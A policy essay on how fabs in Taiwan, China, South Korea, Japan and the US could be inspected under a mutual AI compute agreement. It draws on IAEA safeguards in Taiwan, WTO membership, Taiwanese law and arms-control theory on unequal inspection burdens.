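Beijing turned out to be more flexible than Van Doren had feared. When the IAEA admitted China in October 1983, the Chinese delegate, Wang Shu, called the Taiwan authorities' actions illegal and "null and void". China asked the agency to make its relationship with Taiwan "non-governmental", but according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1984), Wang did not ask for an end to the inspections. In public, at least, Beijing no longer opposed the inspections themselves, only what they implied about Taiwan's status.

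Today the IAEA names Taiwan mainly in footnotes. The IAEA's list of countries with inspection agreements, *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), has an entry for China but none for Taiwan. In a note, the agency says it also applies safeguards "for Taiwan, China" under INFCIRC/158 and a 1969 agreement. In a 2025 report, the IAEA adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote and says it takes no position on status.

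Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, describes the same arrangement on its *IAEA* page as one between the IAEA, the United States and the Republic of China. Since 1995, it has also kept a nuclear expert at Taiwan's unofficial office in Austria to work with the agency. Inspections take place even though each side uses its own name for Taiwan in its documents.

The log in the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan* appears to show 68 person-days of nuclear inspection in the first half of 2025, or about 136 a year at that rate. Four one-day visits a year to each of the five Taiwanese chip sites, with ten inspectors each time, would take 200 person-days. That would be a larger burden than the nuclear inspections, but Taiwan's officials already have experience with inspections.

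The inspections did not stop Taiwan from working on nuclear weapons. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, and Washington then made Taipei shut down the Canadian-built reactor. Taiwan's record has been much better since then. A 2020 op-ed in Defense One, which argued that the IAEA should admit Taiwan, called it a "top performer". The 1988 case suggests that the three-way arrangement depended heavily on American intelligence and pressure as well as on the IAEA's inspectors.

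### Could the nuclear arrangement work for chips?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Taiwan "complicates" their proposal and suggest copying the nuclear arrangement. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept routine and challenge inspections, without becoming a party.

The timing of INFCIRC/158 is a problem for this idea, because the three parties signed it just before the IAEA broke with Taipei. Van Doren concluded a year later that the IAEA's Board would approve no further agreement, whereas a chip agreement would have to be entirely new.

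But the old agreement's coverage has grown since 1971, because it automatically extends to any American nuclear agreement with Taiwan that replaces the one from 1955. Washington and Taipei made such an agreement in 2013 through the unofficial offices that stand in for embassies, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). The two offices made commitments for themselves and for "the authorities they represent", a phrase that avoided naming a government. The Federal Register's *AIT–TECRO Agreements In Force as of December 31, 2007* (2008) notes that agreements of this kind have full force under American law.

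The IAEA has also taken on new work in Taiwan since the break. In 1998 it exchanged letters with Taiwan's nuclear regulator and began applying the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of inspection rules, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission. China had by then been an IAEA member for 14 years. Beijing can evidently tolerate new inspection commitments by Taiwan if they take a modest form and build on an earlier arrangement, but no such arrangement exists for chips.

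Under the Scher draft, China would also have more voting power than it has on the IAEA's Board, where it is one of 35 members and cannot block a decision alone. China could veto an arrangement with Taiwan, or threaten to whenever relations with Taipei worsened. Putting the arrangement in the founding agreement would be safer, because China would have to accept it only once.

The purpose of the inspections would also change. The IAEA checks that nobody in Taiwan is making a nuclear bomb. Beijing wants that assurance as much as anyone, and it needs only the agency's yearly conclusion, not data on individual plants. A chip agreement would have to give Beijing regular figures on the plants that supply its main rival. One weak precedent dates from April 1972, when the IAEA was willing to inspect quietly while telling Beijing "all the details", according to *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in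 Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (Aninoiu, 1972). It is unclear whether the agency ever did so, and Taipei would be unlikely to welcome the idea now. Taipei might accept sharing a single monthly figure for each plant, especially if it received the Chinese figures in return.

A more serious problem would arise if the agency had to leave. Under INFCIRC/158, American inspectors would take over. That works for nuclear material because the United States did not want Taiwan to have a bomb, and acted on that in 1988. But extra chips from TSMC would go mainly to American companies. If the United States cheated on a compute agreement, it would probably use Taiwanese chips, so Beijing would gain nothing from American inspectors in Tainan. A chip agreement would need a different fallback, such as a second neutral agency or a halt to shipments.

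Washington would at least have some leverage over Taipei. In 1971 Taiwan needed American reactors and fuel, and today TSMC needs American chipmaking equipment and design software. Washington could require monitoring as a condition of supplying them. But American companies depend on TSMC far more than they ever depended on Taiwan's reactors, so Taipei could bargain much harder than it did over nuclear inspections.

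### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the WTO

Taiwan is entirely outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only states can join, and Beijing, not Taipei, was represented when governments finished negotiating it in 1992. The new inspectorate also had no older inspection agreement to take over. Members may not trade some of the listed chemicals with non-members, so Taiwan's large chemical industry faces restrictions that Taiwan cannot lift by joining. The Nautilus Institute's *A Black Hole in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* describes Taiwan as effectively a legal and political "black hole" in this field, because its non-state status keeps it out of treaties and export control regimes.

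The Scher draft could produce the same result by accident. Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and chipmaking capabilities that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Taiwan would not be a party under the arrangement that Scher and colleagues suggest, so the draft, read literally, would forbid the world's largest producer of AI chips from making any. An exception for territories that accept inspections would fix this, but Beijing would have to agree to the wording.

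The World Trade Organization (WTO) solved the problem by admitting members that are not states. Any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy can join, and Hong Kong is a member on the same basis. Taiwan applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1990 and waited more than a decade while China negotiated its own entry. Ministers approved the two memberships a day apart in November 2001. China joined that December and Taiwan on 1 January 2002, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or "Chinese Taipei" for short. Taiwan is a full member and can bring trade cases against China.

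Beijing accepted this because it also wanted to join, was admitted first, and did not have to call Taiwan a state. A compute agreement could meet the same three conditions if Beijing wanted the agreement. Negotiators could define a "chip-producing territory" as one that controls its own exports and licenses its own factories, and invite any such territory to join.

Fisheries offer a small precedent that involves inspection. Taiwan and China both belong to the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, Taiwan as a "fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei. The commission's rules allow inspectors from one member to board another's fishing boats on the high seas, and they provide for Taiwan's boats. Boarding a boat on the high seas is much less sensitive than inspecting a fab in Tainan, because the inspectors don't have to enter Taiwan.

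Neutral names take many forms. Wikipedia's *Taiwan and international organizations* lists "Taiwan" in a computing association, "Republic of China" in the Asian Productivity Organization and "Taiwan/China" in a Montessori association. The name probably matters less than whether Taiwan's place is permanent. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 under the name Chinese Taipei, but it needed a new invitation every year. The invitations stopped after voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. If Taiwan's role in a chip agreement depended on yearly invitations, one election could end the monitoring of most of the world's AI chips.

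### Five routes

| Route | Beijing | Taipei | Washington | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan joins under a neutral name | Possible if the text makes clear that Taiwan is not a state | Acceptable with a permanent place and a say over its own plants | Acceptable | A dispute over the name could hold up the whole agreement |
| Three-way agreement with the United States and an agency | Would protest, but might tolerate it | Acceptable and familiar from nuclear inspections | Acceptable if it avoids the look of mediation | Taipei promises Beijing nothing directly |
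| Contracts between the agency and the companies | Easiest, since no Taiwanese official signs | Difficult if the contracts bypass the government | Acceptable | Companies cannot grant immunity or police smuggling |
| Third-country inspectors only | Acceptable if Americans also stay out of Chinese plants | Strongly preferred | Acceptable, though it loses its own inspectors at SMIC | Settles who enters, but not who invites them |
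| Counting Taiwanese chips after export | No status problem, but poor information | Easy, since nobody enters | More work at American ports and data centres | Misses chips that stay in Taiwan |

Membership under a neutral name would give the best monitoring, because Taipei would have the same obligations as every other member and the agency could deal with it directly. It would also require the largest concession from Beijing. The WTO negotiations took more than a decade, and relations between Beijing and Taipei are worse now than they were in 2001.

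Contracts with companies come closest to what Beijing asked of the IAEA in 1983. The agency would sign with TSMC and Micron, and customers such as Nvidia could press them to sign by buying only from plants covered by a contract. A contract can give inspectors access to a loading dock, but if 5,000 chips went missing, the agency would need help from Taiwan's police and customs officers, who answer to Taipei. A company could also cancel its contract, or a court could rule that it broke Taiwanese law. Taipei could pass a law authorising the contracts and ordering officials to help, but that would involve the government even if it signed none of them.

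Counting chips after export avoids the status problem. Suppose monitored plants in South Korea and Japan ship 800,000 HBM stacks to Taiwan in a month, enough for 100,000 chips at eight stacks each. Inspectors elsewhere then count 85,000 finished chips arriving from Taiwan. Taiwan's government reports that another 5,000 went into data centres at home and 4,000 are in stock, which leaves 6,000 unexplained. A packaging plant could easily ruin that many, but nobody outside Taiwan could tell whether the missing chips had failed or been diverted. Micron also packages HBM in Taichung, and some of that memory could reach TSMC without crossing a border. The method would still be useful as a check on other figures, and as a fallback if inspectors had to leave Taiwan.

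Third-country inspectors would solve a different problem from the other routes and would combine well with any of them. Taiwanese voters would be far more likely to accept Swiss or Brazilian inspectors than officials from Beijing. Under reciprocal monitoring, third-country inspectors would also monitor SMIC, so Washington would have to rely on the same agency staff there.

The most promising combination seems to be a three-way agreement with third-country inspectors. Washington and Beijing would sign the main agreement, with a clause letting the agency make arrangements with the authorities responsible for any listed plant. The American Institute in Taiwan and TECRO would sign an agreement on monitoring AI chips. The agency would then exchange letters with a Taiwanese ministry, as the IAEA did with the nuclear regulator in 1998. An annex would list all the world's plants by street address,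 without grouping them by country, and end with a disclaimer like the IAEA's. Beijing would probably announce that the plants were on Chinese territory and Taipei would deny it, but neither statement would affect the count.

Taipei would want the agreement to do more than keep it out of trouble. It would reasonably ask for a copy of every report on its plants, the right to reject inspectors by nationality, and the agency's figures for SMIC. Beijing would be very unlikely to agree to those figures going directly to Taipei, so the agency could send them to Washington to pass on.

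It is uncertain whether Beijing would accept the combination. It has tolerated a similar arrangement in nuclear inspections, and it has more to gain from a count of Taiwanese chips than any other government, since those chips supply most of the AI computing power it worries about. But it could also use the agreement to demand a concession, such as having Taiwanese officials attend meetings as part of the Chinese delegation. Taipei would refuse, and Beijing would then have to choose between holding out for the concession and getting the chip count.

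### Taiwanese law and the legislature

Taiwan has separate legal procedures for agreements with China, which is another reason to avoid a direct deal between Taipei and Beijing. The Cross-Strait Act of 1992 bars Taiwanese agencies from signing agreements with Chinese bodies without special authorisation, and requires Chinese citizens to get permission to enter Taiwan.

Since 2019 the act has set strict conditions for agreements with China that have constitutional or major political effects. Three-quarters of the legislature must be present and three-quarters of those present must approve, once before the talks and again afterwards. With 113 seats, that means at least 85 members present and 64 in favour. The agreement must then win a referendum with the support of more than half of all eligible voters. At a turnout of 72%, roughly that of the 2024 presidential election, about 70% of votes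 would have to be in favour.

Lawyers could dispute whether a fab inspection agreement signed with Beijing would count as political in this sense, but few governments would want to take that risk. Agreements with the United States or an international body normally need only a simple majority. Opponents would no doubt call a three-way agreement a cross-strait deal in disguise, and they would be partly right, since Beijing would receive the results.

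A simple majority is not guaranteed either. The Kuomintang and the smaller Taiwan People's Party have together outvoted President Lai's party in the legislature since 2024. The Kuomintang might like an agreement that eased tension with Beijing, but it could also attack Lai for opening TSMC's plants at Washington's request. In 2014 students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China, which legislators still have not ratified. Inspections at TSMC, the company Taiwanese people often call their "sacred mountain", could easily provoke protests on that scale if people believed Chinese officials would take part.

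Taiwan's security laws would create problems similar to South Korea's. A 2022 amendment to the National Security Act set prison terms of 5 to 12 years for stealing "national core key technologies" for China or another foreign power. The government's list of these technologies includes chip manufacturing at 14 nm or below and some kinds of advanced packaging. Inspectors would most want to install a counter at a packaging plant, so even that modest step could bring them close to protected technology.

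The offence concerns unauthorised disclosure, so legislators could protect TSMC's staff by listing exactly what they may show inspectors. An employee could then legally show an inspector a tray of finished chips, but would still risk prison for revealing a process recipe. The list should also protect the inspectors, who could otherwise be arrested for writing down a yield figure.

### Spying, targeting and the "silicon shield"

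Taiwan has more to fear from inspections than other hosts because China, which would receive the results, also threatens to take the island by force. China's military already knows where TSMC's fabs are, but it probably knows less about where power, purified water and special gases enter each building, or which single building would stop production everywhere if it failed. Inspectors would learn these details when they compared a fab with its plans to look for hidden exits.

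China might also want to seize the fabs intact. TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, can reportedly disable those machines remotely. An inspector who learned how this is done could help China prevent it. Keeping the plans in a safe at the plant, and choosing inspectors whose governments have no stake in a war, would reduce these risks. Limiting inspectors to the exits would be safer still, but they would be more likely to miss a hidden door.

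Many Taiwanese also believe that chips protect the island as a "silicon shield". They think the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs TSMC, and that China would hesitate to attack for fear of losing the chips and wrecking its own economy. Chips may matter less than they think, since Beijing claimed Taiwan, and Washington protected it, decades before TSMC existed. But the belief strongly influences how Taiwanese voters see any agreement about fabs.

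A compute agreement could weaken the shield by encouraging companies to move chip production out of Taiwan. If the dispute over Taiwan's status made its plants hard to monitor, and the agreement barred unmonitored plants from making AI chips, Nvidia would want its chips made in Arizona, where the law on inspections would be clearer. Taipei therefore has an economic reason to make its plants easy to inspect, even if it dislikes the idea.

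The power to order a halt would worry Taipei even more. Beijing's veto under the Scher draft would give it a legal way to shut down much of Taiwan's most valuable business without using force. Taipei could hardly agree unless only the agency could order a halt, on technical grounds written in advance, with a quick appeal to someone independent of both Beijing and Washington.

The agreement could also strengthen the shield a little. Beijing would have its own reason to want the plants open and the inspectors inside, since an attack would end its best source of information on American computing power. This would do little to deter a government that had already decided to go to war, but it might have some effect in the years before such a decision.

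### The January 2026 trade agreement

The United States is already trying to depend less on Taiwan's fabs. Under a trade agreement reached in January 2026, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip production and related industries, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit for them. In return, the United States would cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*.

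How much production will move is in dispute. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes the goal as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of Trump's term. The second target is much smaller, because Taiwan also supplies the rest of the world. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called Lutnick's goal unrealistic and said that the most advanced processes must start in Taiwan. Wu Cheng-wen, who heads the National Science and Technology Council, said that Taiwan would not let its chip industry be "hollowed out".

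The agreement could make monitoring easier because AI chips made in Phoenix don't have to be counted in Tainan. But the change will be slow, since only one of TSMC's Arizona fabs is producing so far. It would be unwise to design a compute agreement that assumes Taiwan will soon matter less. Taiwan's government might also suspect that the United States was using inspections to push more of TSMC abroad. The Stimson Center reports that the pressure to move production has already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

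Beijing opposed the trade agreement. Its foreign ministry repeated that China rejects any agreement between Taiwan and a country that has diplomatic relations with China if the agreement is official in nature or has implications for sovereignty. Washington and Taipei had negotiated through their unofficial offices, as usual, and went ahead with the agreement.

They could ignore Beijing because the trade agreement did not need its cooperation, but a compute agreement would need it. Beijing would have to accept the same kind of document that it had just condemned, between the same two offices, as part of a deal it had signed itself. It might find this easier if the document covered only how to count chips and left out investment, tariffs and any mention of partnership.

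Later that January, Taiwan also took part in Pax Silica without joining it, by issuing a joint statement with the United States on the initiative's founding declaration. A similar statement could let Taiwan commit itself to a compute agreement's rules, but Washington would need wording that Beijing could accept. It didn't need that for Pax Silica, which is an American project that Beijing dislikes anyway.

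## Whether unequal burdens would sink an agreement

Taiwan would open more sites to inspectors than South Korea, Japan or the United States, under an agreement that Washington and Beijing designed to restrain each other. China might lose more at each of its sites than any other host. Governments often sign lopsided agreements, so the inequality may not matter much unless a government whose consent is essential would be better off refusing.

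### What each side gives up

| Host | What inspectors might learn | Worst plausible loss | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's newest processes and the layout of its plants | Help for a Chinese attack, or a halt to production | Less danger from AI; a permanent role in the agreement |
| South Korea | How to make DRAM and stack it into HBM | A much stronger CXMT | HBM sales to China might resume |
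| Japan | Micron's memory processes | Lost sales for Japanese toolmakers | Figures on Chinese AI chips |
| United States | Production in Phoenix and Boise; American designers' orders | A smaller technical lead | A check on Chinese computing power |
| China | Real output, yields, suppliers and restricted tools | Sanctions that stop its best fabs | A check on American computing power |

The burdens differ in kind as well as size. Outside China, the main commercial danger is that a rival learns something useful, and TSMC and SK Hynix have more to lose because they are ahead of their Chinese competitors. SMIC's 7 nm-class process is roughly as advanced as what TSMC sold in 2018, so TSMC would gain little from studying it. American officials would learn much more, because they want to know how SMIC makes chips without the tools they have tried to deny it.

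The United States would bear the lightest burden, since it would open only two sites, one of which has yet to make a chip. South Korea could reasonably object that Samsung would be risking its memory recipes to verify limits that mainly protect the United States and China from each other. South Korea would benefit from any reduction in the danger from AI, but it would do so even if other hosts bore the whole burden. Each host therefore has a reason to hold out for better terms.

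### China's exposure to sanctions

Current American controls, which McGuire described in his testimony, show how inspections could hurt China. Washington treats a Chinese fab as advanced if it makes logic chips at 14 or 16 nm or below, or DRAM at 18 nm or below. American companies may not ship such a fab any tools, even older ones, and Americans may not service its machines. If Beijing truthfully declared that a plant could make 7 nm dies, as a site list would require, it would be admitting that the plant counted as advanced, so the harm could start before any inspector arrived.

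Some plants have a lot to lose by revealing that they make advanced chips. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, publicly described as 28 nm plants, appeared to be working on much more advanced chips. At the time, neither these fabs nor CXMT was on the Entity List, and McGuire wanted them added. He also named several fabs linked to Huawei, some of them across the street from plants already on the list. If an inspector counted AI dies leaving one of these buildings, the count would be evidence of production that is now only suspected.

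Washington already knows much of this and doesn't need an inspector's proof to impose sanctions, since it can add a Chinese company to the list on far weaker evidence than a court would demand. But it also has to persuade its allies. Engineers from allied toolmakers still work inside SMIC and Huawei fabs, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its Dutch lithography machines running without ASML's help. The Netherlands and Japan have largely declined to restrict this servicing. A record of which machines were in which fab, and what they were making, would give Washington a much stronger argument with both governments.

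China's total output is sensitive whether it is high or low. American officials would conclude that export controls were too loose if inspectors found more AI chips than expected, and they could say that the controls were working and should continue if inspectors found fewer.

Beijing would also worry that floor plans could help with sabotage or, in a war, air strikes. Taiwan faces the same danger from China, but more acutely.

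### Why monitoring can rule out a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains how fears like these could prevent an agreement that everyone wants. Arms races are expensive, and a deal to stop one could leave both governments better off, yet such deals are rare. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off. A government could remove the fear of secret cheating, which people usually blame, by letting in the other side's inspectors, but what the inspectors learn could also help their own government in a war or an arms race.

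Their basic model has two governments. One can secretly build up its arms. The other can watch, and can respond with an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. If we leave out a term that discounts the future, the condition is:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects a build-up in progress, and *λ* is the chance that the build-up succeeds in a given period. *S* is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with its new arms than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, either because monitoring detects the build-up or because it succeeds and soon becomes obvious. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain. If *λ* is 20%, *S* is 50, *G* is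 150 and *k* is 2, the cheater expects to gain 28 and to lose 10 + 40*τ*. Monitoring must then have at least a 45% chance of detecting the build-up.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. If it reveals too much, the government that receives the information would gain more by exploiting it than by keeping the deal. The other government expects this and refuses to allow that much monitoring. A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum level of monitoring is no higher than this limit. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a government was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

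The minimum level of monitoring depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Similarly, a packaging plant that hid 6,000 chips a year within the inspectors' margin of error would hardly affect a cap of 10 million. But 6,000 chips is 375 times the 16 H100s that the Scher draft would let anyone keep in an undeclared cluster.

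The condition must be broader for fabs, because the model includes no hosts apart from the two governments. Some level of monitoring must be strong enough to detect violations while making every party and every host lose less than it gains from the agreement. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Each row except the last shows what the hosts would lose at that level of monitoring.

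| Monitoring | Chance of detecting cheating | United States | China | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company records | 25% | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Counts at the exits | 60% | 3 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Exit counts and frequent visits inside | 80% | 8 | 40 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Instruments on the machines | 95% | 20 | 70 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| **Gain from the agreement** | | 50 | 50 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

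If monitoring needs a 45% chance of detecting cheating, an agreement is still possible, even though the burden on China would be more than six times that on the United States. Exit counts meet this threshold, and every host would still gain more than it loses. Company records fall short of the threshold, and frequent visits inside the fabs would leave Taiwan and South Korea worse off than having no agreement.

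Now suppose that exit counts would place a burden of 13 on Taiwan instead of 6, perhaps because the agreement lets Beijing order a halt at TSMC. Taiwan's gain is only 10, so it refuses. Stricter monitoring would burden it even more, and records are still too weak, so the increase in one host's burden leaves no level of monitoring that works.

The other four would still gain 90 together after their own losses, and Taiwan needs only a little more than 3 to accept. Washington and Beijing could give it 2 each. Coe and Vaynman note that their results depend on whether a deal creates a surplus, not on how the parties divide it. By that logic, an unequal burden is a reason to bargain over compensation and prevents an agreement only if nobody can compensate the loser. If Taiwan expected the agreement to make an invasion more likely, its loss might be 110, and it would need 100 in compensation, which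 is more than the other four gain.

Washington could also change Taiwan's choice with threats. If refusing meant a loss of 5, Taiwan would accept a net loss of 3 from joining. But if it joined under pressure, Taiwan would have little reason to help the inspectors, and its next election could bring in a government that had promised to expel them.

### How well the theory fits the record

Coe and Vaynman describe a historical case that closely parallels China's fear of revealing its real output. In the early 1930s, France wanted inspections as part of any general disarmament agreement, and Britain refused. The head of the Royal Navy worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how few supplies Britain had, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspections.

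The negotiations on the INF Treaty show that better inspection methods can rescue a deal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. It could accept the narrower monitoring that inspectors later carried out at Votkinsk and Magna. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections, as they came to think that their generals opposed them largely to hide waste and incompetence. Chinese leaders might reach a similar view if SMIC's main secret turned out to be how many of its chips failed.

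Washington might misread a refusal to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security services partly because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could use what inspectors learned. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which Iraq no longer had. If Beijing closed part of a fab to inspectors to protect it from sanctions, Americans could easily conclude that China was hiding chips.

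The theory is hard to test, because a government that simply dislikes arms control can always say that inspections would endanger its security, and historians may not be able to tell whether that was its real reason. Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic opponents of arms control are powerful mainly because governments refuse inspections strict enough to satisfy them. That seems overstated, since some opponents would reject any agreement with a rival. But the theory is still useful for fabs because it draws attention to what a particular inspection would reveal, which negotiators can change.

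### Are AI chips in the "dead zone"?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 weapons technologies to find which make this problem worst. They consider how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. Wide use matters because inspectors of a common technology may learn about many unrelated things. They call the combination of hard to distinguish and widely used a "dead zone" for arms control.

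Governments reached an agreement in only one of the five cases recorded in the dead zone, biological weapons, and that agreement has no inspections. The other cases include cyber weapons, recent drones and space technology since 1970. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, because a vehicle that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The Americans refused, and neither side found a way to prove that its spacecraft were harmless without exposing them to inspection.

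Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be in the dead zone too, and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They would rather see governments agree on how to behave with such technologies than on who may have them. This is a serious objection to any agreement that depends on telling military AI from civilian AI. It applies less to counting chips, because a mutual compute agreement would cover all AI chips, whoever used them. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar solution for the 1930s in a footnote. The great powers could have avoided having to tell military motor vehicles from civilian ones by banning them all, but their economies would have lost the vehicles. A strict cap on AI chips has the same drawback, while an agreement that only tracked them would cost the economy very little.

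Wide use remains a problem. Vaynman and Volpe leave microprocessors and manufacturing methods out of their data, but expect that most of the technologies they exclude would be widely used and have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. That description fits a logic fab, which works mostly on chips for phones and PCs, better than a packaging or HBM plant, where most of the output goes to AI. Packaging and HBM plants look more like nuclear facilities, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as hard to distinguish by use but isolated from the rest of the economy. Governments accepted intrusive inspections at nuclear sites because inspectors would learn little about anything else.

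### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1967 offer

Most countries accepted nuclear inspections that were very unequal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons had to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear industries, but the five nuclear powers did not. West German and Japanese companies competed with American ones to sell reactors and fuel, and they feared that only their own plants would face interruptions and prying. West German officials also worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, according to a State Department memorandum, *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967, quoted by Vaynman and Volpe).

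President Lyndon Johnson answered the complaint in 1967 by saying that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves" and offering to open all American nuclear activities to inspection except those with direct national security significance. According to *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs 2013), all five nuclear powers eventually signed voluntary agreements with the IAEA, but few inspections took place, because they cost money and checking a civilian reactor in a country that already has the bomb proves very little. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that full inspections in the five nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, compared with the 8,200 that the IAEA's existing work took.

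The offer helped by removing an easy argument against the treaty, but the commercial burden was probably not the main reason for West Germany's hesitation. American officials preparing for a trip to Bonn wrote in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967) that all the German objections came back to Bonn's unspoken reluctance to give up nuclear weapons forever without progress towards reunification. That month the State Department's intelligence chief suspected that Bonn was trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame (Hughes (1967), in *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Two years later, he thought some politicians were using the familiar objections to justify opposition based on nationalism (Hughes (1969), in *FRG*).

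American officials wanted the treaty and may have been too quick to dismiss German complaints. A cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs records that one German official had said industrial espionage was no longer an issue, while another insisted that companies making and processing nuclear fuel still considered it a major concern. But the timing supports the political explanation, since West Germany signed in November 1969, weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and the treaty had not changed.

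Japan's case is similar. It signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976, according to the Government of Japan. The government said publicly that the nuclear powers had to make progress on disarmament first. Declassified documents indicate that it really wanted to avoid upsetting ruling-party members who favoured a Japanese bomb, as The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008) reported. Commercial worries influenced the terms of inspection more than the decision to ratify. Japan insisted on treatment as good as the Euratom countries received, and its inspection agreement with the IAEA, *INFCIRC/255*, requires inspectors to avoid hampering Japan's economic development and to protect industrial secrets.

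Japan compared itself with its competitors as well as with the nuclear powers. Samsung would likewise compare its terms with those for TSMC and Micron before complaining about the terms for SMIC.

Washington could make a similar offer today by inviting inspectors to Phoenix and Boise before asking anyone else to accept them. This would help answer a demand from Chinese state television that the United States first prove that any rules it wanted to discuss applied equally to American companies. The broadcaster made the demand shortly before the AI talks planned for September, in a post about AI models, not fabs, which Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes. But Johnson's offer conceded little because hardly anyone needed to inspect American reactors. Beijing would have a real use for inspections of TSMC, and a few token visits to Arizona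 would not satisfy it.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The burden on companies seems to have mattered more in the failure to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no means of checking compliance. After six years of talks, negotiators had a draft protocol by the spring of 2001 that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and plants and accept some random visits. The United States rejected it in July, when American officials said the visits would endanger companies' confidential information and secret work on defences against biological attack, yet would not catch a determined cheat. American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits.

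In the theory's terms, Washington thought that no level of monitoring could detect cheating without imposing too great a burden. It had good reason to doubt detection. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous agent and destroy the evidence within hours, so even very intrusive visits might find nothing. An advanced fab is enormous, and its output goes through a few loading docks, so inspectors would have a much better chance of counting its chips.

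Burden alone cannot explain the outcome. Britain, Germany and Switzerland also had large drug industries, and they were willing to keep working from the draft. The Bush administration distrusted arms control treaties in general, and in December 2001 announced that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. Countries also disagreed over export controls, which several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen and the United States wanted to keep.

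American chemical companies, by contrast, had helped to design the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied the Senate to approve it, partly because they would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out. If TSMC, Samsung and Micron helped to write the rules for fabs, the inspections might be less thorough, but the agreement would be much more likely to pass a vote.

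### Ways to even out the burden

Starting with limited access would let hosts learn how burdensome inspections are. Baker cites nuclear inspections, which began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. For chips, the parties could begin with exit counts at one packaging plant on each side. Early monitoring might be too weak to deter cheating, so the agreement's limits should also be loose at first. American critics would say that China was using the early years to stockpile chips. Beijing might object that every later stage was an excuse to look further into SMIC.

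Unequal inspection quotas would help less. They would spread out the money and time that inspections take, which are small, but fewer visits would not stop an inspector from reading the label on a restricted tool during the first one. Fewer inspections in Taiwan might calm voters there. Congress would probably refuse to give China a lower quota than its rivals, and Beijing would refuse a higher one.

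Money could compensate companies for delays and some leaked secrets, but it could not make up for a greater risk of invasion. If customers bought 10 million AI chips a year at $30,000 each, a 0.1% levy would raise $300 million, almost twice the estimated cost of keeping resident inspectors at every listed site. Hibbs suggests that the IAEA might divide its costs according to how much verification each country needs. For chips, Taiwan would then pay one of the largest shares, so it would be fairer to charge the buyers. Nvidia, its customers and Huawei would object. Beijing would also be unlikely to let a treaty fund pay Taiwan's government, although it might tolerate payments to TSMC.

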